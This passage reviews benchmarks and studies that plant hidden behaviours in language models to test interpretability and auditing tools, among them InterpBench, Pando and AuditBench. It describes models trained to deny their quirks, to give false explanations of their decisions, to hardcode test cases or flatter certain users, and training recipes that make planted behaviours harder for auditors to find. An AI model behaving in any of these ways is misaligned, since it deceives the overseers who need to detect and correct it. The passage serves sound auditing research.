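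| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.03 |

An earlier comparison, based mainly on hand-found circuits, did not distinguish ACDC from component-level subnetwork probing, so knowing the right answers helped here. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that ACDC beats connection-level subnetwork probing, but 54 percent is barely above chance, and a p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after correcting for four comparisons.

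EAP's low score may be due more to the networks than to the tool. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks made no errors under either kind of swap. If so, the training procedure is a confound in the comparison, because a tool that depends on gradients would do badly here for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models.

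Results from natural networks give some reason to take this seriously. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit-finding tools mainly on four ordinary language models and found that attribution and mask-learning methods did best. EAP and subnetwork probing belong to these two families, although the exact versions differ. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on *MIB*, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

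With no known circuit, Mueller and colleagues had to score most results by faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit disabled, and ∅ is the model with everything disabled. A circuit scores 1 if it reproduces the full model's preference. But two different circuits can score 1, so the score doesn't show which one the model uses. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained an InterpBench-style network for the two-names task, in which they could check each connection against the planned circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also uses InterpBench tasks alongside circuits found by hand, and cautions that a circuit made of heads and a circuit made of connections are not measured in the same units.

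### Are these networks too artificial?

Gupta and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their networks are more natural than compiled ones, which partly answers the objection that nobody needs to interpret a toy network trained to follow a diagram. For the x-counting task, they compared the distribution of weights in one layer with that of a normally trained network. The KL divergence (0 for identical distributions) was 0.16 for the strictly trained network and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also removed the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and measured the loss of accuracy. Over five tasks, the pattern of losses had a correlation of 0.80 with that of normally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks.

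However, the "natural" networks in this comparison are also tiny and do just one thing. InterpBench's two-names network resembles GPT-2 small less closely. Swapping the median component of its circuit changes the answer 99 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for the hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small. The components being compared differ, since the InterpBench network assigns each step of the procedure to a whole layer. Still, GPT-2 small seems to spread the task over many partly redundant components, and a tool that finds concentrated mechanisms may miss spread-out ones.

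The circuits are also very small. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 of them to test whether language models can explain what each component does. Together they have 163 annotated components, an average of fewer than two each. The paper still has a good reason to use them, since language models have probably been trained on descriptions of the famous circuits in GPT-2 small and are less likely to have memorised these.

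The builders reply that a tool has to pass the easy test first. Lindner and colleagues call evaluations on compiled models "a minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results on the largest models. They are right that passing proves little, but their argument about failure is less convincing. It assumes that an artificial network is easier than a natural one in every respect that affects the tool, and the tiny gradients suggest that this is false for EAP. A failure on InterpBench is a good reason to look for the cause, but not enough reason to discard the tool.

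Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to make test networks less artificial by giving each one several tasks instead of one. They trained networks in which several known circuits run through the same MLP and a token at the start of the input indicates the task. One task, checking whether parentheses balance, needed carefully chosen data because random strings almost never balance, so a network can score about 99 percent on them by always answering no. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped that sharing an MLP would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and so provide a test for sparse autoencoders.

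They ran out of time to check whether it did. They also point out that if a sparse autoencoder fails to find the expected features in such a network, the autoencoder may be at fault, or training may not have produced those features.

### Known rules: Pando

If researchers don't need to know a model's mechanism, they can use a real language model and still know exactly what it computes. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 LoRA adapters on Gemma-2-2B, each with a different hidden decision rule. The model is given ten labelled facts about a case and answers yes or no. In one of the three scenarios, the question is whether to break a safety policy, and the facts include the level of oversight, the estimated risk and whether logging is on.

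The hidden rule is a decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth d uses d of the ten facts, and every path checks all d. There are 720 models in total, 20 for each combination of three scenarios, four depths and three kinds of explanation training. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule in more than 95 percent of validation cases.

The three kinds of explanation training are the main innovation. One third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, one third learned no explanations, and one third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different facts. This addresses a weakness of many earlier tests. If an investigator can learn a model's rule by asking, a white-box tool that appears to find the rule may have added nothing.

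Zhong and colleagues put a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the examples the investigator has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. If A is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If W provides none, the best possible predictor gains nothing from the tool. Real investigators are not the best possible predictors, however, so a tool might help them merely by making the examples easier to use.

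The test gives an investigator, GPT-5.1, ten cases with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool on the same ten cases. GPT-5.1 writes a rule, GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 other cases, and the score is the share of those 90 on which GPT-4.1's answer matches the model's. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with 240 models in each column and 90 percent confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

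| Added to the ten examples | No explanations | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but a vote of decision trees replaces GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

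Only the gradient-based tools consistently beat simple observation. Plain gradients measure how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" depends on each fact, and relevance patching refines this method. When the model's explanations of its own behavior were truthful, prompting for them worked better than any white-box tool.

The last row comes from a program that samples decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes their majority vote. It uses no information from inside the model, yet it does about as well as plain gradients in all three groups, and as well as relevance patching in the misleading group. It has an unfair advantage, because it considers only decision trees and the rule is one. But its results show that GPT-5.1 left useful information in the examples unused, so some of the gradient tools' gains may come from making up for GPT-5.1's weak reasoning.

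The evidence for relevance patching is better. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the investigator named the facts the rule depends on, using F1, which accounts for both missed and false facts. F1 was 61.6 without explanations, 68.0 with the tree vote and 78.4 with relevance patching. Relevance patching's gain over simple observation grew with depth, reaching almost 23 points at depth 4.

Accuracy at depth 4 hardly reflects this, because every method scores between 57 and 61 percent. A depth-4 tree has 16 possible endpoints, so ten examples leave at least six unseen, and knowing the right four facts isn't enough to determine the outcomes at those endpoints.

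To find out why the other tools fail, Zhong and colleagues measured what drives the importance score that each tool assigns to a fact in 80 of the models. Whether the fact belongs to the hidden rule explained 56 percent of the variation for relevance patching, 19 percent for plain gradients and 2 percent for the logit lens. For the logit lens, the identity of the fact explained 47 percent, so its scores mostly reflect what the input is about, regardless of how the model uses it. They also let an AI agent try 78 variations on the investigator over about 25 hours, and it improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

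Pando's rules depend on facts that are explicitly labeled in the prompt, which makes the task easier than most real audits. Its narrow training also has side effects, including worse chat quality. Wang and colleagues recovered much of that quality when they retrained 80 of the models with another recipe.

### Known behaviours: AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, the builders know only what the model does. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in the right context. For example, the model may give only positive feedback to people who work at the AI company Anthropic, or fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases.

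The suite's 56 models were made with four recipes, each combining one of two ways to plant a behaviour with one of two ways to train the model not to admit it. To plant the behaviour, transcript distillation trains the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document training instead uses 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. A second adapter is then trained against admitting the behaviour. One method trains it to imitate conversations from which another model has removed the confessions. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to say.

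The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examines a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. With only ordinary chat access, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. It drops the chat format and has the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing 20 or 100 different openings at a time. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. One has the model write the user's messages, and the other forces its replies to begin with chosen words. Without the helper model, none of the three did better than chat alone.

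These gains depend heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. Plain-text continuation succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. The overall average was 58.0 percent, so the rate on the transcript-trained models must have been only about 31 percent. The likely reason is that models that learned a behaviour from documents tend to produce similar documents when they continue plain text. The tool may therefore be recovering the training data, and it might reveal nothing about a model that acquired the same behaviour another way.

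White-box tools show the same dependence on a smaller scale. The table gives the change in success relative to chat alone, averaged over five of these tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering.

| Planted through | Trained against admission by | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Less than 1 either way |
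| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 |

Over all four groups, the changes roughly cancel out. Even the gain in the first row may be slightly too high. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models with 6 of the behaviours, all from the two imitation groups, and their published averages seem to include these models. Tuning can't fully explain the gain, though, because half of the 12 were transcript-trained, and the tools did not help on transcript-trained models.

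### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

A tool can turn up good evidence without improving an agent's investigation, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found it because they first tested each tool's output directly, since full investigations were too expensive to use for tuning. In one such test, a judge who knows the planted behaviour decides whether the output points to it. This is much easier than the agent's task of identifying the right behaviour among countless possibilities.

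On the models that hardcode test cases, for instance, the sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The connection is obvious to a judge who knows the answer, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In other cases the agent barely used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it, which is why having a helper model do this work made such a difference.

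Some tools also misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to misbehaviour it did not exhibit, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. Petri, an automated auditor, supplied summaries of 50 suspicious conversations. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and succeeded in 30.9 percent of runs.

The gap depends partly on the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. But a better agent can't help when a tool's output contains no evidence. Pando helps identify such cases because Zhong and colleagues measured the tools' signals directly. Their sparse autoencoder signals did no better than chance at separating the facts in the rule from the rest, so in that case the tool was the problem.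 For the same tool, Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest instead that the agent sometimes ignores a signal.

### A bug that marked the recipe

After training their first set of models, Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviour they had not planted. In 20 percent of them, the model continued past its own reply and invented the user's next message. Of the 2,240 transcripts with this fault, 2,235 came from KTO-trained models. The cause was a mistake in the KTO data, where on average 11 percent of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the rate of flagged responses fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

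If they had not looked, anyone could have recognised a KTO-trained model from its invented messages, and a classifier trained on the suite could have learned to do the same. The planted behaviours would still have passed every check, because the fault was unrelated to them. Builders need to search for unplanned behaviours and then check whether these occur mainly in models trained with one recipe.

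### Missing comparisons

| Suite | What a tool could wrongly report | How strongly the models show the property | Variety of base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench | Spare components | The 16 main networks passed every swap test in validation | One small network per program |
| Pando | The six to nine facts outside the rule | More than 95% in validation | One |
| AuditBench | Nothing that counts against it | More strongly than the parent model, but to varying degrees | One in the published audits |

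None of the three suites includes clean controls, but this matters much less for the first two because they penalise false positives. In InterpBench, a tool that marks every component as part of the circuit scores poorly, as does an investigator in Pando who names all ten facts. AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours and always guessed the same ten would succeed on 71 percent of the models without examining any of them. The real agent doesn't have the list, but its success rate still doesn't measure how often it would attribute a behaviour to a clean model. Adding clean PRISM-4 models, trained against admission in the same two ways, would make this measurable.

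*AuditBench* also lacks matched expression rates, so document-trained models may be easier to audit partly because some of them show their behaviour more often.

The shortage of base models is the easiest to fix. Sheshadri and colleagues have released a second set on Qwen 3 14B, using the same data and methods. They confirmed that these models show the behaviours they were trained to have and rarely confess to them, but ran their tool comparison only on the Llama models.

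## Experiments that change only how a behaviour is planted

The *AuditBench* results can't separate the effect of a recipe from the strength of the behaviour it plants. To separate the two, researchers have to plant one behaviour in several ways, adjust the models until they show it about equally often, and use the same tools on all of them.

### The trace that narrow training leaves

Fine-tuning on a single subject can shift a model's activations in much the same direction on every text, even text that has nothing to do with the subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this shift in three steps:

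1. They ran the fine-tuned model and its parent on the same 10,000 passages of unrelated text.
2. They recorded both models' activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage.
3. They subtracted the parent's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all passages, separately for each of the five positions.

Write h′ⱼ for the fine-tuned model's activations at position j and hⱼ for the parent's. The shift is then

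δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

Differences peculiar to one passage mostly cancel in the average, so δⱼ contains what fine-tuning adds to every passage.

Minder and colleagues used a method called Patchscope to turn the shift into words. It inserts a scaled copy of the shift while the model processes a prompt that repeats each word, so the model tends to continue with a word that the inserted vector resembles. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the shift to its activations as it generated text. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences alone, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the joke included a cat-themed coffee.

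The study used 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six to play a guessing game about a secret word, and one to express a love of cats. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to identify the subject of each model's fine-tuning, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject.

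| What the agent had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscope, logit lens and steering results, plus 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| The same results, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The trace also survives a harder comparison. For five false facts in two model types, Minder and colleagues subtracted the parent model's activations from before its chat training. The difference then included everything the model had learned from chat training, yet the agent did about as well as in the easier comparison. Chat training on its own left little or no readable trace, so the trace seems specific to narrow training.

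The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by leaning towards cakes all the time, and nothing in the data penalises it for doing so elsewhere. Minder and colleagues tested this by undoing the shift. With P as the projection onto the direction of δ, they replaced the fine-tuned activations h′ with

h′ − P(h′ − h)

which restores the parent's value along that one direction and leaves everything else alone. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. The Gemma model became slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect, so the Gemma result doesn't count for or against the explanation.

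If the documents are too alike, adding different ones should help. Minder and colleagues added 4,000 to 80,000 passages of web text to a set of 40,000 false-fact documents. Even the smallest addition greatly reduced the trace, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a score above 2. They therefore recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, as long as the model still learns the behaviour.

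That condition is hard to meet. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the trace but also weakened the model's belief in the false facts, and the other models showed a milder trade-off of the same kind. Mixing may therefore have reduced readability partly by planting the facts less firmly.

### Seven recipes at matched strength

To remove this confound, Szablewski and colleagues planted three behaviours and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the different recipes gave similar expression rates. The table shows these rates for the OLMo models in their main comparison, measured on 435 prompts that should bring out the behaviour.

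| Planted behaviour | Parent model | Models with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Eight false facts about baking cakes | 3% | 23 to 31% |
| A preference for Italian food | 3% | 9 to 15% |
| Mentioning submarines in military contexts | 21% | 75 to 81% |

Three of the seven recipes are transcript distillation, synthetic document training and direct preference optimisation (DPO), each applied to a finished model. The first two are forms of supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the training text. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Another three repeat these methods with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in.

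The remaining recipe, integrated DPO, has no separate fine-tuning stage. OLMo's developers published their training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could rerun the model's original preference training. They wrote the behaviour into less than 2.5 percent of the roughly 378,000 answer pairs. This imitates a developer accidentally introducing a quirk through a large dataset.

The 61 models consist of 26 based on OLMo 2 1B, 21 based on Gemma 3 1B, and 14 repeats of the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order. Szablewski and colleagues measured expression rates and also tested 1,000 unrelated prompts, where the behaviour rarely appeared. They then gave each model's ordinary output to an investigator that didn't know the behaviour. The investigator could often identify the submarine quirk in the OLMo models trained on documents. They left the document-trained submarine models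 out of their main results because finding a behaviour that is obvious from ordinary output isn't evidence that an interpretability tool works.

Matching within about six percentage points is tight for submarines but loose for Italian food. One Italian-food model has an expression rate of 9.2 percent and another has 14.5 percent. The parent's rate is 3 percent, so the second model gained nearly twice as much as the first. Strength could therefore still explain some of the differences between Italian-food models.

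The submarine models give a cleaner comparison. Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the difference between each model and its ancestor. The last two columns of the table below show how much probability it gave to relevant words, averaged over the last three tokens of the prompt and the first 32 of the response.

| Recipe | Expression rate | Planted examples seen, about | Logit lens, second-to-last layer | Logit lens, last layer |
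|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 7,000 | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 320 | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 368 | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 1,520 | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 1,040 | 0.3% | 68.7% |

In the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the model with the lowest score mentions submarines most often. The ranking also depends on the layer, since the model trained on unmixed transcripts is by far the most readable in the last layer and the least readable in the layer before it. Testing the logit lens on only one of these models, at one layer, could therefore have led to almost any conclusion about how well it works.

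Activation oracles and steering also gave widely varying scores, and the ranking of the recipes changed from one behaviour to the next. The most consistent result was that integrated DPO scored lowest or second lowest on both tools for every behaviour and both base models. The logit lens was an exception for Italian food. Sparse autoencoders were hardly usable, since only one of the 12 Gemma models that Szablewski and colleagues tried them on scored above the level expected from noise.

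Spreading a behaviour through ordinary training may hide it, but integrated DPO differs from the other recipes in other ways too. The integrated submarine model was trained on about 20 times as many planted examples as the unmixed DPO model, at a quarter of the learning rate and with batches eight times as large. A builder would have to vary these differences separately to find out which of them matters.

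### Data source, data order and base model

The wording of the training data can matter as much as the recipe. Szablewski and colleagues trained their original submarine models on existing conversations with submarines added, then made a second set from examples that a language model had written from scratch. At similar expression rates, the models trained on the fully synthetic data were generally harder to read, and the recipes ranked differently. The cause is unknown because nobody has worked out which features of the data make a behaviour readable.

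Data order seems to matter much less, although Szablewski and colleagues tested it only on the cake models, where scores were mostly too low to vary much. Expression rates varied somewhat across the three orderings, from 23.0 to 29.7 percent for mixed DPO, so rates matched under one ordering may not match under another.

Changing the base model from OLMo to Gemma left the ranking of training recipes largely intact for the Italian food quirk, changed it substantially for the cake quirk, and gave mixed results for the submarine quirk. This comparison is also confounded, because Gemma's developers have not published their preference data. Szablewski and colleagues instead took the finished Gemma model and gave it an extra round of preference training on OLMo's data. In the Gemma models, "integrated" therefore means integrated into this added stage, which is less like how a real quirk would arise.

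The choice of reference model also affects the results. The main results compare every model with its last common ancestor, the checkpoint before preference training. Szablewski and colleagues also tried a sibling that had gone through the same preference training without the quirk. Activation oracles and steering often gave similar results with either reference, but the logit lens results differed widely. With no reference at all, scores were generally lower, and the large differences between training recipes for the Italian-food quirk nearly disappeared under activation oracles. A builder therefore needs to publish the reference models along with the population.

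### Students that learn the behaviour from another model

Szablewski and colleagues made 96 more models by distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's outputs. For each behaviour and base model, the teachers were the seven trained models and an untrained one instructed to show the behaviour. Each teacher answered prompts on the relevant topic, and two students trained on its answers, one with unrelated material mixed in and one without. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because shared starting weights could have passed on hidden traits through subliminal learning.

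The students of trained teachers showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified it far less reliably in the students. Accuracy averaged 41.1 percent on the trained models and 16.3 percent on these students. It was lower on the students for every behaviour on both base models, by 5.3 to 55.0 percentage points.

| Teacher's training | Oracle accuracy on the students |
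|---|---|
| DPO, including integrated | 5.6% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| Transcripts | 28.9% |

All the students had the same training objective, imitating text, so the large differences between them must come largely from what the teachers wrote, although the students' learning rates and amounts of training also varied. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned in the ordinary way are easy to read because their training data has an unnatural style. A student instead learns the behaviour from a teacher's normal way of answering and is never trained on that data. This would explain the drop in accuracy, but they did not measure style directly.

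Distillation doesn't always hide a behaviour, since students of the instructed teachers were among the easiest to read. But they are hard to compare with the others because some of these students mentioned the behaviour on unrelated prompts or revealed it in their ordinary output. Every student also has a different base model from its teacher, so these results can't show what distillation does within a single model family.

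### Checking what else the training changed

Among the models of Szablewski and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found pairs that showed a behaviour equally often even though training had damaged one of them. On ordinary questions, one cake model answered normally while another with a similar expression rate repeated itself. They propose five measures for every planted model:

- **Behaviour:** how often it appears with its trigger, and how often without it.
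- **Knowledge:** accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.
- **Chat quality:** a judge's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations.
- **Natural reasoning:** whether a judge can tell the model's solutions to maths problems from its parent's.
- **Natural activations:** the share of words relevant to the planted behaviour that Patchscope finds in the average activation difference, much as in the work of Minder and colleagues.

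All but the first compare the model with its parent, on a scale where 1 means no detectable difference. For reasoning, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1, where d is the fraction of the time a judge is right. A judge who guesses is right half the time, which gives a score of 1, and a judge who is always right gives a score of 0.

The released Pando models did badly on some of these measures. Wang and colleagues took 80 that had learned to make car-buying decisions without explanations and retrained each from its parent with DPO, using the same hidden rule and minimum accuracy. The released models kept 86 percent of their parent's chat quality and scored 0.47 on natural reasoning. The retrained models kept about 94 percent and scored 0.88.

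Wang and colleagues then re-examined 19 OLMo models from the study by Szablewski and colleagues. On MT-Bench, the parent model scores 5.34, models trained on transcripts alone scored 4.56 to 5.14, and models trained on transcripts mixed with unrelated chat data scored 3.79 to 4.15. The models therefore still differed widely in general ability after their expression rates were matched, and some apparent effects of the recipe may come from this loss of ability.

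For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues built a suite of clinical models from Llama 3.1 8B. The models favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. Of the 603 models they trained or merged, 163 showed their bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it. Among these, the models trained with DPO kept more of the parent's medical accuracy than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. The difference was 10 to 17 percent of the parent's accuracy across the three biases.

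Their advice to prefer DPO needs a qualification, because plain DPO mostly failed in this suite. On the age bias, the models chose the biased answer in only 17 percent of cases, and 43 percent of their responses contained no readable answer. Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding an ordinary supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO objective, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer.

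### Merging back towards the parent

A builder can also repair a model after training by averaging its weights with its parent's. If W₀ is the parent's weight matrix and W₁ is the trained model's, the merged matrix is

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

The model is unchanged at q = 1 and reverts to the parent at q = 0. For a LoRA adapter, W₁ = W₀ + BA, so the formula simplifies to W = W₀ + qBA. Merging then only requires scaling BA by q, with no further training.

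Wang and colleagues tried this on a model with the age bias. Moving q from 1 towards 0.5 raised its medical accuracy from 82 to 97 percent of the parent's and its reasoning score from 0.91 to 1. The bias stayed as strong as before down to q = 0.8, but was too weak to pass their threshold at 0.6 and below. The average benefit across the suite was smaller. Merged models had the best combined score for every bias, but they beat unmerged DPO models by only 0.003 to 0.012, and the confidence intervals overlap for two of the biases.

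Merging may do little to hide the trace that Minder and colleagues found. Scaling down an adapter shrinks the change in weights but keeps its direction. For small changes, the shift in activations should also shrink and keep its direction, and Patchscope rescales the shift before decoding it. The clinical suite can't be used to test this, because its models had almost no trace to begin with.

### Does mixing in unrelated data help?

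The three studies give different answers, but they also ask different questions.

| | Minder and colleagues | Szablewski and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated data | Web text | Web text for documents, chat data for the other recipes | Chat data |
| Planted to unrelated | From 1:0.1 to 1:2 | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| Held constant | Number of planted documents | Expression rate | A minimum expression rate |
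| Main outcome | Readable trace | Success of several tools | Similarity to the parent |
| Result | Trace much weaker | Oracle accuracy lower in two comparisons, higher in two, similar in four | Reasoning less natural in all six comparisons |

The most important difference is probably what the researchers held constant. Minder and colleagues kept the number of planted documents the same and let the behaviour weaken, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour equally strong, which sometimes meant training the mixed models harder. The mixed DPO cake model was trained on about 6,750 planted examples and the unmixed one on 2,688. For Italian food, the mixed DPO model was trained with ten times the learning rate of the unmixed one and much smaller batches. This extra training may have offset any concealment that the unrelated data provided.

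Mixing also cannot help when there is no trace to remove. Among the 19 OLMo models, Wang and colleagues found a clear trace only in the two cake models trained on documents, where 22.5 percent of the words were relevant without mixing and 25.2 percent with it. In the other 17 models the figure was below 6 percent. Most of the models that Minder and colleagues studied had learned from documents, including all those in their mixing experiment, so mixing may work only on models trained that way. The two cake models still conflict with their result, since they too were trained on documents and mixing did not help them at all. This might be because they were trained on hundreds of documents rather than 40,000, or because they have a different base model.

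Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do it, because models pick up the style of the added data. After DPO with one chat dataset, 11.1 percent of the models' maths solutions used bullet lists, compared with 1.5 percent of the parent's. Training on the chat data alone made reasoning similarly unnatural, so the planted bias was not the cause. But with supervised fine-tuning on the gender bias, mixing raised medical accuracy from 79 to 96 percent of the parent's. Whether to mix therefore depends on whether unnatural reasoning or lost accuracy matters more for the tool under test.

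One compromise is to mix in text that a model wrote in its own normal style. The distilled students come closest to testing this, because their unrelated data consisted of their teacher's own answers. Mixing in this data lowered oracle accuracy by an average of 17.4 points for students of transcript-trained teachers, raised it by 9.8 points for students of document-trained teachers, and made little difference for the other students. Using the teacher's own answers as the unrelated data evidently did not make the effect of mixing predictable.

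### Are realistic models harder to read?

Szablewski and colleagues found that a more realistic training process usually made behaviours harder to find. Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens worked better the more a model resembled its parent. Among the 19 OLMo models, logit lens scores correlated with knowledge (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58).

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Both studies examined the same models, and the integrated DPO models are realistic in both senses, since they went through something like ordinary training and stayed close to their parent on all the measures. The results differ because of the tool. The positive correlations hold only for the logit lens applied to a model on its own. Wang and colleagues found no reliable relationship for activation oracles or for the logit lens applied to differences between models.

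The logit lens without a reference barely works on these models. Szablewski and colleagues found that it never gave relevant words more than about 0.08 percent of the probability, no higher than their estimate of noise. The correlations therefore compare very faint signals with even fainter ones, and they mostly reflect the training objective. A randomly chosen DPO model had a 96 percent chance of a higher logit lens score than a randomly chosen supervised one with the same behaviour. The DPO models also kept more of their general ability than the supervised ones, and it isn't clear from the data whether that ability made them more readable or DPO caused both.

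The Pando models provide better evidence because each hidden rule appears in two models, the released one and the retrained one. The logit lens tended to improve more where retraining restored more knowledge and chat quality. Changes in the four measures of similarity to the parent explained 25 percent of the variation in the logit lens's improvement beyond what the depth of the rule explained. Of the nine methods tested, only circuit tracing also showed a significant relationship, and leaving out a single model could make it disappear.

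In a related analysis, Wang and colleagues traced a misleading correlation between general ability and ease of recovery to differences between the planted rules. Across the 80 released models, those with more general ability had rules that were easier to recover with nearly every method. But this was also true for an investigator who saw only ten of the model's decisions, and a model's exam score can't affect how informative ten correct decisions are. Some decision trees check three facts but give an answer that depends on only one of them. Simple rules like these are easier to guess, and planting them does less damage to the model. The correlations disappeared once the researchers accounted for this.

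Comparing two versions of the same rule removes any constant advantage that an easy rule has. But harder rules may still respond differently to retraining, especially since they often needed more aggressive settings.

In the clinical suite, the direction of the relationship depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more relevant words in models with the race bias when they had kept more medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but fewer in models with the gender bias when they had kept more chat quality (−0.40). Wang and colleagues also correlated their five measures with the auditing agent's success for three biases and four sets of tools, and only one of the 60 correlations survived correction for multiple tests. The models are not fully independent, since 58 of the 163 are merged versions of DPO models and some of these come from the same original.

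Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their link between realism and readability is only a correlation. The recipe effects that Szablewski and colleagues found are stronger evidence, because the researchers chose each model's recipe. However, most combinations have just one model, and each recipe changes several things at once. Merging could test more directly whether resemblance to the parent matters. In the model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 moved the model closer to its parent and left the bias equally strong. Running the same tools on many such pairs would hold the training data, recipe, seed and expression rate constant.

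## Tools trained on populations of models

A tool trained on a population of models learns only from the kinds of model the population's builders thought to make. Whether it works on other kinds depends on how varied the population is, and it isn't obvious which sort of variety matters.

Most earlier weight-reading tools, like ProbeX, sort models into known classes. *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models* (Duszenko and Bielak) provides 100,000 image-generator adapters in 264 classes for this kind of work. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) presents networks that take adapters as input and respect the symmetry between the factors B and A. But an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't list the classes in advance, so newer tools answer questions in ordinary language.

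An early tool of this type read activations, and its results suggested that adding more kinds of training data can reduce accuracy. In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) trained one language model to answer yes-or-no questions about another's activations, then tested whether it could detect lying. It was right about 75 percent of the time after training on sentiment alone, but only about 50 percent of the time, roughly chance, when they added emotions and languages to the training data. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

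### Making a fine-tuned model describe what changed

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced the method behind introspection adapters, in which a single LoRA adapter makes any fine-tuned version of one base model answer a question about its own fine-tuning. If W₀ is the base model's weights, Δ the change from fine-tuning and T the trained adapter, the combined model has weights

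W₀ + Δ + T

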